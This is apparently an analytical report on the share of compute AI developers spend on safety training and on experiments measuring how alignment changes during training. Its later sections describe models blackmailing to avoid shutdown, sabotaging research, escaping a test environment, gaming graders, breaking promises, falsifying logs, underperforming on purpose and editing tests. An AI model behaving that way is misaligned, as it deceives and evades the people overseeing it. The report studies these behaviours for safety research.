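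DeepSeek saw a milder form of the same problem. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the reasoning gradually drifted between languages during reinforcement learning. Adding a reward equal to the proportion of words in the target language prevented this drift.

These cases count against the premise that spending more compute on a trait makes it more robust. The language habit depended on whether the reward covered it, and covering it took almost no extra compute. But a program can easily check which language a text is in, and no comparable check exists for honesty.

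### The published figures side by side

A dash marks an unknown figure. The FLOP figure for V4-Pro and the 221,000 hours for Olmo 3 are calculations from published data.

| Model | Compute by stage | Safety examples | Total examples | Needed for a safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | Pretraining 2,664,000 H800-hours; longer texts 119,000; post-training 5,000 | – | – | Safety's part of the 5,000 hours |
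| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | R1-Zero 101,000 H800-hours; data creation 5,000; R1 41,000 | 12,000 reinforcement learning prompts; 106,000 answers for the reward model | 146,000–158,000 reinforcement learning prompts; 804,745 fine-tuning examples | Safety examples in fine-tuning; answer lengths in the final stage |
| OLMo 2 1B, on Tülu 3 data (2025) | – | At least 14,534 preference pairs | 378,301 preference pairs; 866,138 fine-tuning examples | Safety examples in fine-tuning; tokens per example |
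| Olmo 3 (late 2025) | 32B Think: pretraining about 47 days on up to 1,024 H100s; post-training about 9 days, or at most 221,000 GPU-hours | – | 7B Instruct: 2.15 million for fine-tuning; 260,000 preference pairs; 170,000 reinforcement learning prompts | A count of safety examples and their tokens, which the open data allow |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | Post-training above 10% of pretraining cost | – | About 85,000 agent tasks, plus other data | Number and length of alignment episodes |
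| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | Pretraining about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | – | – | Cost of each specialist; tokens used with each |
| CantoneseLLM v2, two models (2026) | Reinforcement learning 1,697 GPU-hours; fine-tuning 154; preference training 129; continued pretraining 302 TPU-hours | – | – | Alibaba's alignment compute |
| Gnani.AI's Indic model (2026) | Fine-tuning about 17,205 GPU-hours; released reinforcement learning run 763 | – | – | Safety's part of each stage |

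### Why closed developers may differ

None of these recipes is a reliable guide to what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google does. R1 is nearly two years old, and DeepSeek changed its methods substantially with V3.2 and again with V4. The small teams had tiny budgets and a narrow goal. They could also build on post-training or data that larger companies had already paid for, whereas a frontier developer has to create most of its models' good behaviour itself.

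Closed developers probably do more capability RL than open ones. DeepSeek argued in late 2025 that open models lagged on hard tasks partly because their developers used too little compute for post-training. If closed developers used more, and most of the extra went to reasoning and agent tasks, the share of their post-training compute that went to safety could be even lower than R1's.

Developers of closed models also have reasons to do more alignment training. They sell to businesses that need predictable behaviour, and some publish long documents on how their models should act and train on them. Anthropic's constitution is one such document, and it has no obvious counterpart in DeepSeek's 12,000 harmlessness questions. R1's 0.2–0.4% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit for a closed model.

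The gap between prompt shares and compute shares is more likely to carry over, because agent tasks have made capability episodes even longer since R1. A developer could narrow the gap by also training safety in long agent tasks, for example by having a model work for hours in a system where it must respect a restriction. Each safety episode would then take about as much compute as a coding episode, and safety's share of compute would be much closer to its share of prompts.

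## What companies report about safety's share of their compute

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish training costs as DeepSeek does, but both have given figures for the compute they devote to safety. These figures can't be compared directly because each is a percentage of a different total.

| Figure | What it covers | What it is a percentage of |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 20% (July 2023) | A promise to research on controlling superintelligent AI | Compute that OpenAI had secured by then |
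| Anthropic, about 6% (July 2026) | Safety research | One week's compute for AI R&D |
| Anthropic, about 12% (July 2026) | Safety research | The part of that week's compute used for AI-led R&D |
| OpenAI, about 20% (August 2026) | Safety monitoring | The compute cost of the work it monitors |

None of these is a share of post-training.

### Anthropic's estimate of 6%

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic estimated that safety research had taken about 6% of the compute it used for AI R&D between 13 and 20 July. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this estimate alongside measurements of how much of the company's R&D is done by AI and how well the company oversees its AI agents.

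Anthropic detailed metrics for monitoring the speed of AI development only days after Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown. Its reason for tracking compute is that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (Wheatley, 2026). EconoTimes reports that Anthropic also discussed how companies could agree to reserve some compute for safety or cap the compute that AI research agents use.

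Anthropic calls the 6% conservative. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company did not count work that advances both safety and capability as safety research, and it left out the separate compute that runs its safety classifiers. If a tenth of Anthropic's R&D compute went to work that advances both, counting all of it as safety would raise the share from 6% to 16%. Published coverage of the estimate includes no figure from Anthropic for such work, so it is unclear how conservative the 6% is.

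Anthropic apparently used an automated classifier to sort its compute into categories. Park (2026) writes in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean account of the disclosure, that an outsider would need two things to check the result. These are category definitions published with the figures and a chance to rerun the classifier on a random sample.

The 12% is harder to interpret because the accounts disagree. IT之家 and Park both present it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-led R&D, while EconoTimes presents it as AI-led R&D's share of all R&D compute. The first reading has more support. If it is correct and safety took 6% of all R&D compute, AI-led work can't have used more than about half of the total, or its safety research alone would have exceeded the 6%. If AI-led work used a quarter of the total, safety took about 4% of the remaining compute.

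Safety's share might be higher in AI-led work because that work includes fewer of the very large training runs. Anthropic also reported that Claude led about 26% of its R&D work in August, but it estimated this by grading a sample of tasks, so the figure doesn't measure the compute AI-led work used.

### Whether the 6% includes training Claude to behave well

Neither IT之家 nor EconoTimes reports whether Anthropic counted the safety and character training of its released models. Anthropic excluded work that advances both safety and capability, which suggests that it left out at least some of this training. Kaplan says Anthropic's models learn honesty and coding in the same stage. If the classifier treats that stage as one job, the honesty training would not count as safety research, because the job clearly advances capability. A separate run that taught only refusals might count if Anthropic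 regards training a product as research.

Anthropic warns against reading the 6% as a measure of effort, since safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. A team studying why a model lied may work for months on experiments that use few chips. This is a reasonable defence of a low number, but a share of R&D compute is still poor evidence of what a model was trained on.

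Suppose a company uses 1,000,000 GPU-hours for R&D, including 60,000 for safety research. Its final training run takes 100,000 hours, close to the proportion Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI in 2024, and 50,000 of those are post-training. Safety research then uses more compute than all of the released model's post-training. If alignment training takes 1% of post-training, it uses 500 hours. Even if the company counts those hours as safety research, it could double or eliminate them and its published share would still round to 6%.

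Safety research can change how a model behaves even when little compute goes to safety in the final training run. A company might use 10,000 hours to find a better way to teach honesty and only 100 hours to apply it to the released model. A count of the final run would leave out the research that made those 100 hours effective.

The choice of week also affects the result. If the company starts a large pretraining run that raises its weekly R&D compute by half, safety's share falls from 6% to 4% even though the safety researchers have as much compute as before. Because a final post-training run may last only a few weeks, a one-week snapshot can easily miss it. Anthropic expects its figures to shift if developers coordinate on slowing down.

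### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI made the best-known commitment of compute to safety in July 2023, when it promised a new Superalignment team 20% of the compute it had secured to date, to be used over four years. Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, led the team, which was to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people.

The promise was smaller than it sounded because the words "to date" excluded any compute OpenAI acquired later. Suppose OpenAI's capacity was 100 units in the first year and doubled every year, totaling 1,500 units over four years. If OpenAI meant a fifth of its original capacity in each year, safety would get 80 units, or 5.3% of the total. If it meant a fifth of one year's original capacity, spread over the four years, safety would get 20 units, or 1.3%.

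Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had never settled how to calculate the 20%. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told the magazine that its compute never came close to the promised level and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike resigned that month and wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI disbanded the team.

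These accounts come from people who had left OpenAI or were unhappy with it, and the company does not appear to have published figures that would confirm or refute them. But the accounts are consistent, and if OpenAI had delivered the compute, it could have shown this fairly easily. The episode is better evidence of how OpenAI treated one research team than of how it trained its models. The Superalignment team's research concerned future systems, so OpenAI could have given the team all the promised compute without adding any safety training to GPT-4o.

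### Monitoring costs and the August 2026 pause

OpenAI's second 20% figure is for a cost it says it already pays. In August 2026, the company announced a new system to monitor its riskiest work. The system adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. OpenAI said it would not pass the cost on to customers.

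Two events led to the change. In July, models that OpenAI was testing for offensive hacking skills got out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. On 7 August, an unreleased model, Astra, did so well in internal tests that OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in the company's safety framework.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, while it strengthened its research systems and had testers attack them. On 19 August, Constantin reported that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold and that the company was using smaller runs to test its safeguards. Anthropic said it saw no need to slow down.

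If the system monitored everything OpenAI ran, a 20% overhead would make up 17% of the company's total compute, because it would add 20 units of monitoring to every 100 units of other work. If it monitored only 30 of those 100 units, it would add 6 units and make up 5.7% of the total. That is close to Anthropic's 6%, but the two figures are hardly comparable because Anthropic's covers studying models rather than monitoring them.

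Like the misuse classifiers, monitoring leaves the model's weights unchanged. It would become part of alignment training only if OpenAI used the findings to reward or penalise the model. Otherwise, doubling the compute spent on monitoring would not make the model more likely to respect a restriction when unmonitored.

Judging by Anthropic's oversight figures, this kind of safety work can use a lot of compute. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its internal agents in August, and that its real-time monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. A second system checks completed work, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and passes about 50 of them to people. The compute needed for this monitoring grows with the number of agents at work, whether or not anyone trains a new model.

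The pause is another reason to distrust measurements taken over short periods. Safety's share of OpenAI's R&D compute probably rose while reinforcement learning was paused and safety testing continued, unless the company used the idle chips for other capability work. A share measured in those two weeks would have made OpenAI look more committed to safety research than one measured in June, without showing anything about how the next model learned to behave.

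### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta are not known to have published a comparable figure. xAI's chart for Grok 4 compared reinforcement learning with pretraining but did not show safety training separately.

The total compute used by Google's and Meta's AI labs is uncertain, which makes safety's share of it harder to calculate. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used around 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. For Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab, Epoch AI first has to decide which of the parent company's compute belongs to the lab. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that it tries to include frontier AI and basic research and to exclude ordinary business uses such as recommending advertisements, but it does not know how much of DeepMind's work supports Google's other products. If such a lab used 6 units of compute on safety research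 and 94 on other AI research, safety's share would be 6%, but counting another 100 units of research for search and advertising would reduce it to 3%.

### Counting published research

Without compute figures, outsiders can still measure what share of a company's published research concerns safety. This is easy, covers many years and works for companies that disclose little else. But it is a poor substitute for compute figures, mainly because companies keep secret most of their work on making language models more capable and have less reason to hide safety research.

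A trend in safety's share of a company's papers may reflect a change in what the company is willing to publish. Suppose a company runs 100 research projects, 10 of them on safety, and publishes 8 of the safety projects and 8 of the others. Half of its papers are then about safety, although only a tenth of its projects are. If it becomes more secretive and publishes only 2 of the others, safety's share of its papers rises to 80% with no change in the research.

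A publication count also depends on which sources it includes. Anthropic puts many of its safety results on a separate alignment blog, so a count limited to its main research page would miss them. Google DeepMind's many papers on biology, weather and other sciences lower the safety share of its publications, but that share doesn't show how the company divides its work on language models. A count also gives the same weight to a study that took one researcher a week as to a project that used thousands of chips. At best, publication counts show that a company has an active safety programme.

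### What outsiders have been able to check

METR, an outside evaluator, has seen some of Anthropic's compute data. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

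METR studied how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research, not how much of that research concerned safety. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and that it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

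If that is right, the balance between capability and safety can change a lot while compute shares stay the same. A company could keep safety research at 6% of its R&D compute while its capability research became twice as productive. Safety research would keep up only if AI sped it up by as much, but METR's evidence comes largely from tasks with clear answers, and much of safety research doesn't have clear answers.

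METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Lorica adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

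Despite these limits, METR publicly disagreed with the company. METR read a private version of Anthropic's risk report and other unpublished data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. For its earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw unredacted drafts and asked Anthropic for further evidence in writing and in conversation.

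An evaluator with this kind of access could probably check a safety share as well. It would need job records like those Dean and Larsen propose. It would also need a definition of capability work, such as Westover and Sheffield's, changed so that it doesn't count all alignment training as capability work. Companies wouldn't have to publish sensitive data. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a proposal for tracking how much AI research is done by AI, suggests that companies could share the most sensitive measurements only with governments or outside auditors. An auditor could then publish a percentage and keep the GPU-hours behind it private.

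Anthropic plans to go further and place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would monitor measurements such as the 6%. But if Anthropic keeps the redaction rights it had over METR's work, they might be able to confirm the 6% but not be free to say how much of it, if any, went into training Claude.

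## Experiments on how behaviour changes with the amount and kind of training

Even an audited safety share would not measure how well a model's alignment training worked. The argument from unequal spending assumes that a model learns a trait more robustly when its developer spends more compute on it. Several groups have tested this by changing the amount and content of alignment training and measuring the model's behaviour afterwards, or by following its behaviour as capability RL went on.

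### Demonstrations and reasons

Many of these experiments use a kind of test that Anthropic published in 2025. In one version, an AI agent reads a company's email and learns that the company is about to shut the agent down. It also finds evidence of an employee's affair, which it could use for blackmail. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* explains that the researchers deliberately left the models no harmless way to reach their goals, and that models usually preferred ethical means when they had them. The results are therefore better for comparing training methods than for predicting how often a model will misbehave in real use.

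In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used three such tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) to find out why Claude 4 models misbehaved. As a first remedy, they had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar scenarios and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

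They then generated new responses to such scenarios with an extra instruction, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to work openly within society's rules, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant's actions were no better than in the first dataset, but it more often explained the ethical reasons for them. Training on these responses reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

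| Data used to fine-tune Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good actions | About 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good actions with ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same kind of data, scaled up | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Nearly tripling the size of the best set of scenarios cut misbehaviour from 3% to 1%, but adding reasons had already cut it by 12 percentage points with no increase in tokens.

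The advice dataset had a twenty-eighth as many tokens as the largest dataset and resembled the tests much less, but it worked equally well. In its examples, the user faces the ethical problem and the assistant only gives advice, without using tools. Much of the dataset's effect came from a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%, so a similar amount of less careful advice had very little effect.

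Fine-tuning on any of these datasets takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in a large reinforcement learning run. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, fine-tuning the running example's model on 85 million tokens would take about 0.16% as much compute as its coding training, and 3 million tokens would take about 0.006%. These figures exclude the compute Claude used to draft and rewrite the data.

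Training on the advice dataset also led to better results on a broader automated audit of the model's behaviour. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the tests, and it almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on such scenarios. A developer could therefore spend a lot of compute on alignment and get an excellent score on one test, but still have a model that behaves badly in other situations.

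Kutasov and colleagues concluded that capability training was mostly not the cause of the original problem. Nearly all of Claude 4's alignment training was ordinary chat, so the model had little guidance on how to behave as an agent. They think it fell back on expectations from pretraining, which included stories about dangerous AI. In one test, Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

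Making the training more varied helped with this gap. The researchers took chat prompts containing harmful requests and, without changing the requests, added more complex instructions and descriptions of tools the model had no reason to use. Reinforcement learning on a mix that included these prompts improved behaviour in the agent tests faster than training on the plain chat prompts did.

The tests cover a few kinds of misconduct, and Anthropic ran them on its own models. Anthropic had pretrained the models before it published the blackmail test, so the published test could not have been in their pretraining data, but the models might still have recognised the scenario as artificial. Kutasov and colleagues also say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

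### Teaching the principles first

Model Spec Midtraining, a method from Anthropic's fellowship programme for researchers, puts the explanations even earlier in training. After pretraining, the model trains on synthetic memos, reports and blog posts that discuss a specification of its intended values, and then on examples of the behaviour.

A small experiment with cheese isolates the effect of the explanations. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, Chloe Li and colleagues trained one model on documents that attributed its taste in cheese to pro-American values, and an identical model on documents that attributed the same taste to affordability. They then fine-tuned both on the same statements about which cheeses the models liked. The first model went on to favour pro-American positions on policy, and the second came to prefer accessible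 products in areas such as art and fashion.

In the main experiment, the researchers tested two of Alibaba's Qwen models in scenarios where an agent learns that it will soon be shut down. They compared the method with deliberative alignment, an OpenAI technique that trains a model to reason about its written rules. The Decoder gives these average rates of misaligned behaviour:

| Model | Starting rate | Deliberative alignment | Model Spec Midtraining |
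|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The advantage over deliberative alignment was 43 points for the older model and 7 for the newer one. A developer with a model like Qwen3-32B would have got most of the improvement from deliberative alignment alone.

The researchers also found that models which had read the documents needed 10 to 60 times less fine-tuning data. Huxiu's *阿莫迪让AI自己“长”出道德，终于见效了？* (2026) specifies that this compares models that reached a similar level of safety. The saving doesn't account for the compute used to train on the documents themselves. Suppose a model would normally need 60 million tokens of alignment fine-tuning, and reading the documents reduces this to between 1 and 6 million. If the documents contain more than 59 million tokens, the developer has used more alignment compute in total, even though safety's share of post-training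 compute has fallen.

The content of the specifications also mattered, as those that explained the values behind their rules worked better than lists of rules. Models given only rules tended to reinterpret them to justify harm, for instance by treating their own deletion as an irreversible action that a rule forbade. But Li and colleagues studied only one form of misalignment, and they did not train the models with reinforcement learning afterwards.

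### Whether early alignment training survives reinforcement learning

Anthropic and OpenAI have both tested whether such early training lasts, with different results.

Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small, Claude Haiku-class model. One, the baseline, had only general fine-tuning. The other three were first trained on documents about Claude's constitution, and two of those were also fine-tuned on harmlessness or on questions about the model's values. All four then went through the same reinforcement learning. The versions with constitutional training were better aligned at the start and remained so throughout, though the baseline also improved.

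However, the reinforcement learning in this experiment used environments chosen to teach harmlessness, so it rewarded the same kind of behaviour that the earlier documents encouraged. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the benefit would last through a long run of training on mathematics and coding.

*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published by OpenAI in March 2026, describes an experiment on three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 documents, or about 340 million tokens, in which fictional AIs behaved well. It trained the second on the same number of documents in which AIs behaved badly, and the third skipped this stage. All three then received the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

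The effect of the documents depended on how closely a test resembled them. On multiple-choice questions about scenarios similar to those in the documents, the copy trained on documents about good AIs did best and the copy trained on documents about bad ones did worst. In seven chat tests, these two copies mostly scored about the same, and both did as well as or better than the copy trained on neither set. In agent tests, which included tests for secretly breaking rules and cheating on impossible coding problems, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly.

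OpenAI used about 113 times as many tokens as Anthropic's advice dataset contained, but saw a much smaller effect. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the models, the tests and the later training all differed. OpenAI's documents described which action a fictional AI chose and why, while Anthropic combined explanations of Claude's constitution with carefully written conversations. Either the content or the kind of reinforcement learning could explain why one company's effect lasted and the other's faded. Finding out which would require training models on each kind of document and then testing each with both kinds of reinforcement learning.

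OpenAI's results are also evidence that capability RL doesn't always reduce alignment. Alignment improved during RL on every chat test except the one for blackmail, although none of the rewards concerned safety. Scores on the multiple-choice questions stayed level or fell slightly for the copy trained on good AIs and for the baseline.

### Varying the safety share in small models

A few studies vary the proportion of safety data directly. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) reports results for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, trained on mixtures of the same size in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the prompts were unsafe. Only the 25% mixture kept successful attacks below 9%, needless refusals below 10% and the usefulness score above 81%. Because the total was fixed, each extra safety example displaced one that taught something else, and past a certain point a higher safety share made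 the model worse overall.

The same researchers tested the effect of removing parts of the reasoning in the data. With the full reasoning, 10.9% of attacks succeeded on two sets of harmful prompts. The figure rose to 19.2% when the data left out discussion of the user's intent, and to 21.9% when it left out discussion of consequences. Removing the discussion of consequences also lowered the model's usefulness by 16.4 points.

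*GR-SAP* (2026) examines how to keep a model safe while fine-tuning it on mathematics. The researchers mixed in generated safety examples at ratios from 0 to 0.3. At 0.1, OLMo 2's harmfulness score fell from 2.94% to 1.67% with one mathematics dataset and from 3.02% to 1.38% with another. Larger ratios often made the results worse. As the ratio approached 0.3, the score of Meta's Llama 3 rose from 0.86% to 8.07% with the first dataset. The researchers suggest that too many safety examples introduced noise that blurred what the model had learned about safety.

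Both studies found that a moderate amount of safety data worked best, but frontier developers cannot use either result to choose a share. The models were small and learned from prepared text instead of their own attempts at long tasks. The tests also measured responses to harmful requests, not restraint in agent tasks.

### Behaviour over the course of o3's reinforcement learning

For capability RL, the most detailed evidence comes from OpenAI's o3. OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, from part of its capability RL, before any safety training. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports how the model's reasoning changed across these checkpoints. "Metagaming" here means reasoning about who might be scoring or monitoring the model when nothing in the task brings this up.

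In alignment tests, the share of attempts in which the model's reasoning mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although OpenAI had not trained it on any alignment tasks during this period. Metagaming also rose in a test where the model's reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning alone does not explain the increase. The model also searched more often for the program that would grade it.

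How often the model misbehaved changed less consistently during the run than how it reasoned about oversight. In one test, the model fills in a private survey about what powers it should have and must then give a safety board a copy. Its rate of misbehaviour on this test fluctuated during training and ended close to where it began. In many other alignment tests, the rate stayed high or rose.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, asked whether the later checkpoints cared more about what a grader would reward. Asking a model directly would not settle this, because it might recognise the question as a test. Instead, the researchers fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented articles and memos. One copy learned that OpenAI's grader rewards a certain choice and that someone else, such as users or OpenAI's leadership,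 prefers the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. Then

grader gap = rate of the choice when the grader wants it − rate of the choice when the other party wants it.

A model that ignored both parties would have a gap near zero, and one that followed the grader would have a large positive gap.

The first experiments used trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across four checkpoints and 14 coding tests, the average gap grew whenever the grader was one of the two parties. It changed much less when the documents set other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. The rise was clear in some tests and uncertain in others.

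They then made the model choose between honesty and finishing a coding task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could complete the task only by using that tool.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

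The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when the documents it read described a grader that rewarded honesty, and far less honest when they described one that rewarded finishing. Before reading any documents, it broke the promise close to 87% of the time. Capability RL had apparently made the model's promise-keeping depend much more on what it expected a grader to reward, without removing its ability to keep a promise. A second test, on falsifying reports to a regulator, gave similar results.

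The researchers tested the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified whom a model had been trained to please, but it did poorly on the model trained to please users. The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and the checkpoints are labelled only from early to late. The results therefore show that behaviour changed during capability RL, but not how much it changed per doubling of compute.

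### What later alignment training changed

OpenAI also compared the last of these checkpoints with the o3 it released, which had been through alignment training in between.

| Test | Metagaming, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs to avoid a penalty | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Underperforming so as not to lose deployment | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
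| Claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | – |

The first row is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the gap thesis, because training after a long capability run almost eliminated a behaviour that the model had shown nearly every time. But the second row shows the opposite change, so the same training did not improve behaviour everywhere. OpenAI is unsure how to interpret the first result, since the model may have learned to behave well for good reasons or merely to stop writing down its thoughts about oversight.

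*Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming training* (2025), an earlier study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, had the same difficulty. It tested training against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Højmark and colleagues report that this training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders during training. OpenAI adds that the released o3 sometimes remarked that it seemed to be in an alignment test, and that such thoughts affected how often it misbehaved. A low rate of covert actions after training can therefore reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both.

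This makes it harder to relate the amount of alignment training to its effect. If a model has learned to work out what its grader rewards, more alignment training might mainly teach it which situations call for good behaviour. Its test scores would then improve with every increase in compute, but it might not behave any better when it thought nobody was checking.

### When the rewards favour breaking a rule

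The o3 run involved very little successful cheating, and models that do learn to cheat can change much more. Anthropic studied such models in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), using environments from its own model training. Højmark and colleagues cite the study as evidence that rewarding a model for cheating can make it misbehave in situations unlike those in training. OpenAI ran some of the study's tests on the o3 checkpoints and found no misaligned answers. The two results are consistent if the harm depends on what reinforcement learning rewards, and not only on how much of it is done.

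Højmark and colleagues found further support in two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to edit the tests. On one choice of coding style, the average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 points for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently judged that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the training more deeply.

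In one remedy, called inoculation prompting, the developer changes only the training instructions, telling the model that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable in this setting. A model that then cheats is following its instructions, so the reward no longer teaches it to act against its developer's wishes. A 50-token instruction would add only 0.1% to the tokens in a 50,000-token coding episode, so the method could change behaviour a lot while barely changing the share of compute counted as safety.

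Højmark and colleagues describe this as a partial remedy. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common fixes can hide the problem, so that the model behaves well until something in its context triggers the old behaviour. Ordinary tests could miss this if they don't include the trigger.

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Xinjie Shen, 2026) describes a more controlled experiment on Qwen3.5-4B. The model had to complete computing jobs, partly by calling an outside service, and its instructions limited how many calls it could make. It could finish the basic job within the limit, but exceeding the limit earned more reward. One version was trained only on the reward for work. A second version also lost a fixed amount of reward if it broke a rule at any point in an episode.

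| | Before training | Reward for work only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a rule | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Finished the job without breaking a rule | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Share of possible work done when extra calls were allowed | 83% | 99.9% | 96.5% |

With little work, the penalty turned a harmful training run into a beneficial one. Because a program checked the rules, the penalty needed hardly any extra compute.

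The timing of the penalty also mattered. When Shen added it only after the model had learned to break the rules, further training reduced the violations but did not eliminate them.

Shen also varied the share of tasks that rewarded rule-breaking, with no penalty in place. After equal amounts of training, the model committed profitable violations in 18.8% of attempts if a quarter of its tasks rewarded them, and in 81.3% if all of them did. But with the quarter mixture, the rate reached 97.9% after 128 training steps, so the ordinary tasks had only delayed the violations. A developer who tested the model early would have wrongly concluded that this mixture was fairly safe.

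Rule-following carried over to new kinds of work, but not completely. Shen took models trained on resource limits and tested them in a workflow where the rules about evidence changed partway through. The model trained with the penalty finished without a violation in 89.1% of attempts, compared with 53.1% for the model trained on work alone. In a harder variant, where an approval message created new obligations, the model trained with the penalty did 99.8% of the work but obeyed all the rules in only 62.5% of attempts.

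That last result looks like a small-scale case of the gap thesis, because the model could do the new job but often missed the new rules. But it is weak evidence for the argument from unequal spending, since the same training episodes rewarded both the work and the compliance. The jobs may also have been much easier than the rules. Shen used one small model and fairly simple tasks, and says that nobody has tested whether the effect grows with model size.

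Reinforcement learning on tasks with no such conflict may do little harm. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that training with verifiable rewards improved reasoning without making models less safe. This is consistent with OpenAI's midtraining experiment, in which chat scores improved. Real training sets probably contain both kinds of task, and a count of capability compute does not distinguish them.

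### The missing experiment

No published study appears to repeat the same capability run with different shares of compute going to safety. Anthropic varied alignment data without varying capability RL, and OpenAI tracked a capability run that included no safety training. Shen comes closest, but changed the rewards and the mix of tasks, not the share of compute that went to alignment.

The available results suggest that alignment training has much of its effect early, with a few million well-chosen tokens sometimes producing most of the improvement. They cannot show whether a model needs more alignment training as its capability run gets longer, and the argument that unequal compute shares are a safety concern depends on this. A falling safety share is harmless if 3 million tokens of good advice work equally well after a short capability run and after one a hundred times longer. But if the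 longer run requires a hundred times as much alignment training, a developer that keeps the old amount has a serious problem.

A direct test would give several copies of one pretrained model the same amount of capability RL on the same tasks, and add a different amount of alignment training to each. If the total amount of training were fixed instead, more alignment training would mean less capability RL, and researchers could not tell which change had affected the model. Other copies would get neutral training in place of alignment training, in equal amounts, to rule out the effect of training for longer. The researchers would then repeat the experiment with a shorter capability run, and with a different kind of alignment data.

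They would also need to measure capability and alignment on equally unfamiliar tasks. Most of the studies above test alignment in new situations but check capability, if at all, on standard benchmarks. A model that keeps 90% of its skill and 60% of its good behaviour in a new setting supports the gap thesis only if the setting tests both on about equally unfamiliar tasks.

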